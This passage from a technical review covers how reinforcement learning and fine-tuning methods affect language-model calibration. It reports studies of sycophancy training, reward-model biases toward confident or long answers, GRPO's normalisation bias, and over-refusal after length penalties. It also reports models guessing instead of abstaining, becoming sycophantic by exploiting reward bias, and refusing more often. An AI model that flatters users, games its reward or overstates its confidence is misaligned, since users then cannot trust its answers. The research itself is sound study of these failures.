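If a reward for confidence is enough to damage calibration, an explicit one should do so easily. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on questions with a planted wrong answer. The model received +1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words of high certainty. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confidence appeared as a side effect.

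The sycophancy training had a tiny effect on calibration. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trivia and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The difference between the sycophancy-trained model and the model before training could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledges this, and uses "collapse" in the title to mean a state the trend might lead to.

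This result doesn't show that calibration is robust, because the experiment had little chance of finding damage. Qwen3-8B already corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts sampled before training. If all four answers in a group contradict the user, their rewards hardly differ on that point, which gives GRPO little training signal.

The measurement also matched the training poorly. The rewards depended on what the model wrote, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the letters A to D at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A model could learn to write "definitely" in every reply without changing those probabilities. Asking the trained model to state its confidence as a percentage, or counting the words it used to express certainty, would have tested the kind of confidence that was rewarded.

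### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a checking program instead of a reward model, so a reward model's bias toward confident prose can't be the problem. The usual criticism is that the program gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering maximizes its expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero, even at one chance in a hundred.

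In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument mainly about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. To illustrate the resulting habit of guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

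A penalty for errors changes the sum. Let a wrong answer cost $k$ points. Answering then earns on average

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,k$$

and this beats the 0 points for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make abstention worthwhile below a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k)=t$, which gives

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9. Kalai and colleagues give 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which appears to be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. They propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is above it. People then don't have to agree on one penalty for all purposes.

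Kalai and colleagues describe an ideal test-taker, but GRPO would push a model the same way by trial and error. Suppose the model writes four replies to a hard question: one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Training makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the abstention as much as each wrong guess. If no guess is correct, all four advantages are zero, so training discourages abstention on some questions and never encourages it.

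All of this concerns the choice to abstain, and a model that abstains less doesn't necessarily become surer of its answers. It could guess every time and add "20% sure" to its worst guesses without losing any reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) explains that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't favor overconfidence or underconfidence. It also doesn't stop stated confidence from drifting. If training teaches a model to answer questions it used to decline, and the percentages it gives don't fall to match, the model ends up overconfident even though the training never rewarded high percentages.

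Training for reward does still push the token probability of the likeliest answer towards 1, for the reason that Tian and colleagues gave.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The loss in supervised fine-tuning penalises overconfident probabilities, which a right-or-wrong reward doesn't do, so supervised fine-tuning should leave a model better calibrated.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two kinds of training on three Qwen3 models. They used 500 training examples for each task and defined confidence as the probability of the final answer token. On CommonsenseQA they found the following, in per cent:

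| Model | Starting accuracy / ECE | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |

GRPO produced the most accurate models, and supervised fine-tuning produced the best calibrated ones. The methods ranked in the same order by expected calibration error (ECE) on the other three datasets, two of which the models had not been trained on.

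GRPO lowered ECE compared with the starting models because the models got more questions right while staying almost certain of everything. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so accuracy and ECE add up to average confidence. After GRPO, that sum rose from about 97% to 98% for the smallest model and from about 97% to 99% for the largest. Yaldiz and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

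They then sampled 64 replies to each question from the starting models to find out why the models were so certain. In 95% to nearly 100% of the replies, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99. They concluded that GRPO had no calibrated replies to reinforce. This can only be part of the explanation, because a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness would not have favoured less certain replies even if the sample had contained many.

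In their next experiment, they took a question on which the model was nearly certain and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different choice. The final answer followed the borrowed reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Apparently the last token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Any uncertainty in the model must therefore show up in the reasoning itself or in how often repeated attempts reach different conclusions.

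This makes it hard to measure how confidence changes when training shortens a chain of thought, because the probability of the final token may be near 1 both before and after training, whatever effect the shortening has.

Reasoning also complicates the comparison between the two training methods. The supervised models learned to give the answer token without reasoning, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the better calibration after supervised fine-tuning may come from skipping the reasoning. Testing the starting models without reasoning would have shown how much.

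A group at MIT reports something worse than a failure to improve. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write that rewards for correctness alone often degrade calibration and lead to more wrong answers in domains outside the training. The university's own account of the work, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), reports that standard reinforcement learning left models worse calibrated than the base model they started from. (The same group adds a Brier score to the reward as a remedy.)

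The two groups may both be right. Yaldiz and colleagues' models began with an average confidence of about 97%, so they had almost no room to become more confident, and any gain in accuracy would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that starts out less certain could become much more confident. The two groups probably also measured confidence differently. The MIT method has the model state a confidence score, which can change independently of the probability of the answer token. Accuracy rose on Yaldiz and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets, but those closely resembled the training tasks. On less similar tasks, the accuracy gain might disappear while the added confidence remained. Measuring both kinds of confidence on the same trained models would resolve much of the apparent disagreement.

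### A bias inside GRPO

The last cause is a division step in GRPO, and it is separate from the choice of what to reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division can produce extreme overconfidence by itself.

One experiment used a forecasting task in which the model states a probability $\hat p$ that a yes-or-no event will happen, and the outcome is partly random. The reward is $\ln \hat p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability, so a sound training algorithm should produce a calibrated model.

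GRPO goes wrong, for example, when an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the group's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

1. The event either happens or it doesn't, and the same outcome applies to all four forecasts.
2. If it happens, the four rewards lie close together, between −0.51 and −0.11. Their standard deviation is 0.15.
3. If it doesn't happen, they lie far apart, between −0.92 and −2.30, because the logarithm punishes a confident miss severely. Their standard deviation is 0.52.
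4. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale. It enlarges the modest gains from a confident hit and shrinks the heavy losses from a confident miss.
5. Averaged over many such events, the confident forecasts now look better than the honest one.

The table gives the average advantage of each forecast, with the "yes" outcome counting for 0.7 and the "no" outcome for 0.3:

| Forecast | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
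|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Without the division, the true probability ranks best and 0.9 ranks worst. With the division, 0.9 ranks best, and training makes the model less likely to forecast the true probability.

Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form. Write $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ for the reward when the event happens and when it doesn't, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average rewards in the two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ for the typical standard deviations. For large groups, the expected advantage is approximately

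$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A]\approx\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

The correct expression has the same two terms without the $\sigma$s. In effect, GRPO replaces the true odds of $p$ to $1-p$ with odds of $p/\sigma_1$ to $(1-p)/\sigma_0$. In the example, the new odds are 4.6 to 0.58, so GRPO trains the model as if the event's probability were about 0.89 instead of 0.7.

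The error then compounds. When the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal and there is no bias. As forecasts gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ grows relative to $\sigma_1$, which increases the bias and pushes the forecasts further up. Below 0.5, the same process pushes them further down.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, using a toy model that only chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, the model chose either 0.01 or 0.99 for every category. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real cell experiments in which biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes. They used PPO as a comparison in both tests.

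| Training | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy, counting any forecast above 0.5 as a "yes", was nearly the same throughout, at about 0.75 on the synthetic data and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR data, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

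The CRISPR figure for GRPO is probably somewhat worse than a careful developer would get. The GRPO run's validation reward began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late point as the other runs to see where it was heading. On the synthetic data, changing the number of updates or the cap on their size barely affected the result, which makes the division a convincing explanation.

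GRPO's tendency to favour short correct answers and long wrong ones is a separate problem. *RL in Name Only?* traces much of it to training on wrong answers. Bereket and Leskovec removed the division by answer length in their CRISPR runs, so this tendency can't explain the overconfidence there.

### Could this bias act in a length-penalty run?

The effect probably doesn't occur here in the form that Bereket and Leskovec describe. Their derivation requires a random outcome that every answer in the group shares and a reward whose spread depends on that outcome. Lamparth and colleagues' reward has no random outcome, because a given answer to a given prompt always gets the same reward-model score and the same length penalty. Dividing the four advantages by the same number doesn't change their order or proportions, so within a group it can't turn a less rewarded answer into a more rewarded one.

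Rescaling rewards within each prompt can change how much different prompts count, because it enlarges small differences between nearly tied answers. If such a difference reflects a slight preference for a confident tone, it influences training as much as a large difference in quality on another prompt. A small bias in the reward model could therefore matter more than its size suggests.

Still, Lamparth and colleagues describe their GRPO as standard, so the unpenalised runs would have used the same division. Those runs didn't become more overconfident, so the division alone can't be enough to increase overconfidence. It might interact with the length penalty, which changes which groups are nearly tied. A simple test would be to repeat the λ = 8 runs without the division.

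Training that rewards a model for accurately estimating the chance that its own answers are correct is closer to the forecasting task. The match is still imperfect, because each answer in a group can be right or wrong separately, whereas all the forecasts in a group share one outcome.

### A case where GRPO improved calibration

GRPO doesn't always harm calibration, even when it keeps the division. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to telephone calls about banking. Privacy makes real calls hard to obtain, so they trained on artificial speech and tested on real recordings. The GRPO reward was one minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

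ECE fell at every utterance length, and it fell further with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning:

| Length of the correct transcript | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 tokens | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.198 |
| 9–15 tokens | 0.409 | 0.195 | 0.085 |
| 16–22 tokens | 0.331 | 0.135 | 0.078 |
| 23 tokens or more | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.080 |

Fewer errors must account for a good part of this. The word error rate fell from 66% to 37% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 22% after GRPO. But the confidence also changed. The supervised model often kept writing after the speaker had stopped, sometimes for a hundred words or more, and its token probabilities stayed high. After GRPO, the probabilities dropped sharply past the last spoken word. Surplus words fell from 25 to 8 per hundred words of correct transcript.

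The reward explains much of the difference from the right-or-wrong case. It gives partial credit and penalizes every invented word, so a model loses reward in proportion to the words it generates without evidence. GRPO therefore cut surplus text and improved calibration in the same run, although the reward did not directly favor brevity. Kumar and colleagues also tried adding a term for matching the correct length, which raised the word error rate slightly in the main comparison, from 16.8% to 17.4%, but they report no calibration figures for it.

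Supervised fine-tuning came second here and first in Yaldiz and colleagues' tests. The training data may explain the difference. Yaldiz and colleagues' supervised models learned from questions much like those in the test, while Kumar and colleagues' models learned to fit artificial voices, including their glitches, and then had to transcribe real callers.

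## The theory: why penalising length can favour confident answers

A reward model's preference for confidence did little visible harm in Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, so a theory of their result has to explain why adding the penalty would make the harm more visible. One explanation follows from the standard formula for the model that RLHF training aims to produce.

### The formula for the optimum

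RLHF trades reward against distance from the starting model. For one prompt $x$, it looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and the second sum is the KL divergence. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models' answers, derives the solution as follows.

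1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier $\eta$ for that constraint.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero, which gives $r(x,y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\eta=0$.
3. Solve for the logarithm and exponentiate. Everything that doesn't depend on $y$ goes into one constant, $Z(x)$.

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

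The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. An answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a tilt of the starting model towards high-reward answers. The tilt is weak when β is large. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-reward answers among those it could already produce.

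Now put in the length penalty, with $S$ for the reward model's score and $\ell$ for length in tokens, and compare two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(a)}{\pi^\star(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S(a)-S(b)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\,(\ell_a-\ell_b)}{100\,\beta}\right)$$

The last factor is 1 when the two answers are equally long, so the penalty never changes the odds between a confident answer and a hedged one of the same length. It can favour confidence only by moving probability from longer answers to shorter ones.

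### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, which start out equally likely, and β is 1. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Start | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 80 | 5.0 | 33% | 51% | 12% | 2% |
| Short and confident | 30 | 4.5 | 33% | 31% | 55% | 61% |
| Short and hedged | 30 | 4.0 | 33% | 19% | 33% | 37% |
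| Both hedged answers together | | | 67% | 69% | 45% | 39% |

Without a length penalty, the weights are $e^{5.0}$ = 148 for the long hedged answer, $e^{4.5}$ = 90 for the short confident one and $e^{4.0}$ = 55 for the short hedged one. The two hedged answers together make up 203 of 293, or 69%. At λ = 4, the long answer loses 3.2 points and the short ones lose 1.2 each. The weights become $e^{1.8}$ = 6.0, $e^{3.3}$ = 27.1 and $e^{2.8}$ = 16.4, and the hedged share drops to 45%.

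The penalty moves probability from the long answer to the two short ones. The reward model scores the confident short answer half a point above the hedged one, so the confident answer gets 62% of their combined probability at every λ. Without a penalty, the same preference applies, but the reward model also favours the long answer, which happens to be hedged. The two effects nearly cancel, so the hedged share barely changes, from 67% to 69%. Under the theory, this would explain why Lamparth and colleagues' control runs stayed at their starting confidence.

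### What the result depends on

The most important condition is that hedged answers to a question are longer, on average, than confident ones. Write $H$ for the hedged share, and $\bar\ell_h$ and $\bar\ell_c$ for the average lengths of the hedged and confident answers that the model currently gives. Differentiating the formula for the optimum gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda}=-\frac{H(1-H)\,(\bar\ell_h-\bar\ell_c)}{100\,\beta}$$

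A stronger penalty reduces hedging only while $\bar\ell_h$ exceeds $\bar\ell_c$. Suppose a fourth answer is long and confident and scores 5.5, so that confidence adds half a point at either length. The hedged share is then 38% at both λ = 0 and λ = 4, so the model's answers get shorter but no more confident. The effect can also reverse if the long answer in the original table is the confident one, such as an essay full of assertive detail. The hedged share would then rise from 19% to 33%.

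The reward model's preference for confidence doesn't appear directly in that derivative, and part of the fall happens without it. If both short answers score 4.5, the hedged share still falls from 73% to 55%, because the most heavily penalised answer is a hedged one. The preference determines where the fall ends. As the penalty grows, the hedged share approaches 50% with no preference and 38% with the half-point preference.

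The preference matters much more at a low β. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02, where half a point multiplies the odds by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. A fully trained model would practically always give the long hedged answer when λ is below 1 and the short confident one when λ is above 1. If the reward model preferred the short hedged answer, the trained model would hedge in both cases.

No real run fully reaches the policy the formula describes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO optimise objectives that only approximate the one the formula is based on. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the group, which in effect raises β. 600 updates shortened the answers by only a sixth. The formula is useful for predicting the direction of a length penalty's effect, but it's a poor guide to the size of that effect in a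 short run.

The theory also covers only the prompts used in training, so it doesn't support the assumption that a habit of dropping hedges carries over to the confidence percentages a model states. It doesn't predict that the model will get fewer questions right, either.

A length penalty can also make abstention more likely, because "I don't know" is the shortest answer. If we add it to the original three answers with 5 tokens, a poor score of 1.0 and the same starting probability as the others, its share rises from 1% without a penalty to 4% at λ = 4 and 12% at λ = 8. The same penalty could therefore make a model drop its caveats and refuse more often, which would fit the excessive caution that Miao and colleagues saw in models trained this way.

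### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues treat their experiment as one instance of a general problem. A reward model relies on several surface features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. These features correlate with each other, and each carries some information about quality. If developers correct for only one of them, training may shift another in the language model's answers.

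They prove that this can happen in a simplified model, where the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let the reward give length a weight of $a$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and a second feature in the starting model's answers. Removing the weight on length shifts the average of the second feature by

$$\Delta=-\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}$$

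Whether confidence rises or falls depends on the sign of its correlation with length, $\rho$, as in the worked example. If confident answers tend to be short, $\rho$ is negative, and removing the reward for length raises confidence.

This expression does not include the reward's own weight on the second feature. The paper usually describes a correction as freeing optimisation pressure that then shifts to another feature, so that description is a bit misleading for its own simplest case. In that case, rewarding length had been holding confidence down, because long answers tend to be less confident, and the correction removes that effect.

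The outcome of a correction depends on whether another irrelevant feature moves and on what happens to true quality:

| Label | Other irrelevant features | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| R0, successful mitigation | No change | Rises |
| R0 (contaminated) | At least one moves | Rises |
| R1, bias substitution | At least one moves | Unchanged (neutral) or falls (harmful) |
| R2, overcorrection | No change | Falls |
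| R3, silent non-op | No change | Unchanged |

Another label, R4, applies when the outcome depends on which answers developers used to estimate the bias, for example on whether people or a language model rated them. R4 can't apply when λ is fixed, because it then doesn't depend on any estimate.

Lamparth and colleagues classify their λ = 8 runs as harmful R1, taking TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the irrelevant feature. This is correct by their definitions, but the label doesn't show that little of the change was in confidence. If confidence had stayed level, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. The definitions also don't require the change in the irrelevant feature to have caused the loss of quality, so the R1 label doesn't show that rising confidence contributed to the wrong answers.

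### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers to see whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still track length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish successful mitigation from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test set has perfect quality ratings.

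The proof uses three features: length, a second irrelevant feature such as confidence, and quality. The reward model adds them up with equal weights, and the correction removes length. Four starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their answers. With β at 1, the optimum shifts like this:

| Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
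|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | R0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | R0 (contaminated) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | R1 (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | R2 |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed from them is the same. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and the test set contains no information about the starting model.

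This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If developers sample them from the starting model and know β, they can reweight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate how the trained model would behave. The estimate fails when training shifts most of the probability to answers the starting model hardly ever gave.

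Tests that only compare rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change the rankings, but the formula for the optimum shows that it has the same effect on training as doubling β.

In practice, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test gives some indication of how well optimising against it will work. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a model against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the outcome of optimisation was 0.61 with PPO and 0.75 with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes many answers and the reward model picks one.

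The remedy is to train one model with the correction and one without, then compare their quality and every other feature of concern. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is sufficient, a result that follows almost directly from the definitions. The comparison only covers features that someone thought to measure, so a developer who tracks length and sycophancy can still miss a change in confidence.

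### Do the conditions hold in practice?

*Reward Bias Substitution* offers three further pieces of evidence. The most useful is a re-test of two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The second, from *One Bias After Another*, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction.

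As intended, the fitted curve cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval prompts (a set of general requests) from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 on AlpacaEval and from 0.08 to 0.10 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the four newer reward models, the remaining bias favoured short answers on AlpacaEval and long ones on GSM8K.

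A length correction fitted across prompts can penalise length too heavily within each prompt if the prompts that call for long answers also tend to score higher for some other reason, because the fitted curve attributes those higher scores to length. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation between length and score affects them. A replication of the main experiment that replaced the fixed λ with a fitted correction would have to fit it within prompts.

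The effects on quality were small and mixed. In a pairwise comparison that adjusts for length, the fitted curve's choices did slightly better for two reward models and slightly worse for two. The largest loss was 3.6 points of GSM8K accuracy, for one model. The activation method did better, with gains on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. However, three of the five people who ran the comparison also worked on that method, and they left the competing method at a default setting. Nobody measured confidence or any other feature of the selected answers, so the test doesn't show that the bias moved to another feature. It does show that a correction can pass its own check and still leave a bias.

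The reward model from the main experiment was one of the five. Before correction, the correlation between its scores and length within AlpacaEval prompts was only 0.13. If scores for a prompt typically vary by 5 points and lengths by 50 tokens (both guesses), a λ of about 1.3 would cancel this correlation. The runs used 4 and 8, so most of the penalty may have rewarded shortness rather than removed a length bias.

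The second check is for correlated features in models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues reanalysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140). The models also gave separate one-word verdicts, and whether these sided with the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the open-ended response.

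In the main experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, although the theory might lead us to expect an increase. The two measures of sycophancy differ, since one counts endorsements of bad behaviour and the other counts answers the model abandons when challenged. The direction of the link between length and sycophancy also varies. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a model optimised to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic. Because the correlation can be positive or negative, the theory is consistent with nearly any result unless someone first measures the correlation in the starting model.

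The third piece of evidence is a survey of 30 published corrections. Five of them lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of those in the re-tests just described. The papers on another twelve report that quality improved after optimisation, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The papers on the remaining thirteen didn't measure quality after optimisation. None of the papers on the 30 corrections measured confidence, so nobody would have noticed if a length correction had made a model overconfident. That is a reason to test for overconfidence, though it isn't evidence that it happened.

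### Rival explanations

Several other mechanisms could link brevity to overconfidence, and most of them don't need a reward model that likes confidence. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Hedges | Stated confidence | Accuracy | A test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model prefers confident answers | Fall | Rises if the habit carries over | No prediction | The effect shrinks under a reward model indifferent to confidence |
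| Hedges are the cheapest words to cut | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | The effect is just as large under such a reward model |
| Less reasoning gives less evidence of error | Fall in the chain of thought | Too high on questions with hidden mistakes | Falls on multi-step questions | One-step questions show no harm |
| Short texts come from confident registers | Fall | Rises | Roughly unchanged | Asking an unpenalised model for short answers has the same effect |
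| Accuracy falls and confidence stays put | No prediction | Unchanged | Falls | An equally disruptive penalty on commas does the same |

Researchers have found evidence for parts of the reward-model explanation, but not for the whole. Leng and colleagues showed that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence than to those that state low confidence. For the link with length, Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models can write more when they are unsure, and that these verbose answers are less accurate than concise ones. This may not be quite the link the theory needs, because the length penalty acts on differences between answers to the same question. If models write longer answers to harder questions, hedging and length will correlate across questions. Nobody has yet measured both links and the resulting change in confidence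 in one training run.

Hedges add tokens, but the number varies a lot. "Probably" adds about one, while a paragraph of caveats may add sixty. If the penalty affected hedges only through their length, the paragraphs should go first and single words should mostly survive, so it would help to count the two separately. "I think" and "I know" are the same length, so the penalty gives no reason to swap one for the other. This explanation also predicts no change in a percentage that the model gives on request, so it can't account for the small rise at λ = 8.

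A model that reasons less may catch fewer of its own mistakes. This idea has some support for chains of thought, since models trained to reason at length write out doubts and backtrack. But it doesn't fit the main experiment well, because the instruction in every TriviaQA run was to give only a guess.

The explanation from register is plausible and easy to test, but it is still conjecture because none of the evidence above addresses it. Quiz answers, headlines and dictionary entries are short and rarely contain hedges, so a model trained on them might associate brevity with certainty. In the formula for the optimum, this would appear in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as a high starting probability for confident wording among short answers.

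The last explanation fits the main experiment's results best, because most of the added overconfidence there came from a drop in accuracy. But it doesn't explain why accuracy dropped. Two possible causes are disruption from a strong penalty and the reward model's tendency to score invented details highly, but both are still guesses.

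## Experiments that train doubt out of a model's reasoning

One rival explanation for overconfidence after training for brevity is that models catch fewer of their own mistakes when they reason less. In two 2026 papers that test part of this idea, Jeonghye Kim and colleagues trained models on reasoning with few words of doubt, and accuracy on hard mathematics usually fell. Other groups have removed much of the doubt from models' reasoning without losing accuracy, so the effect on accuracy depends a good deal on which doubts are removed.

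### How self-distillation passes on certainty

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy (the "teacher") gets extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The model in training (the "student") gets only the question. In the version that works on the student's own text, training goes like this:

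1. The student writes a chain of thought $y$ for question $x$.
2. The teacher, with the solution $c$ in its prompt, processes the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The general form of the loss adds up the KL divergence between the two over all positions, where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$:

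$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Suppose the student would write "Wait" at one point with probability 0.20, and the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, with probability 0.02. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence at that point is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.30. Training reduces this divergence by making the student less likely to write "Wait". The teacher's certainty is justified because it has the solution, but the student learns the same certainty and won't have the solution when it answers real questions.

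Kim and colleagues measured the divergence between teacher and student at each token. It averaged 0.076 over 1,642 frequent tokens, but was about twice that for "Wait" and almost seven times that for one form of "Hmm". So the teacher and student differ most where the student starts to express doubt. Because the loss has no length term, the shorter responses are a side effect of greater certainty, the reverse of Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

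### Shorter traces, lower scores

Kim and colleagues tested how much a visible solution changes a model's reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen, 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten epistemic markers in its responses: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below is calculated from their averages.

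| Extra information in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution cut the markers far more than it cut the text, so the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 isn't just a result of shorter responses.

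Kim and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 800 of its own correct responses. One version was trained on responses of about 12,000 tokens that the model had written unaided, and the other on responses of about 2,000 tokens that it had written with the solution provided. They tested both versions on competition mathematics, including the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME24 and AIME25), the hardest of these tests.

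| Test | Before | After unaided traces | After solution-guided traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME25 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC23 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

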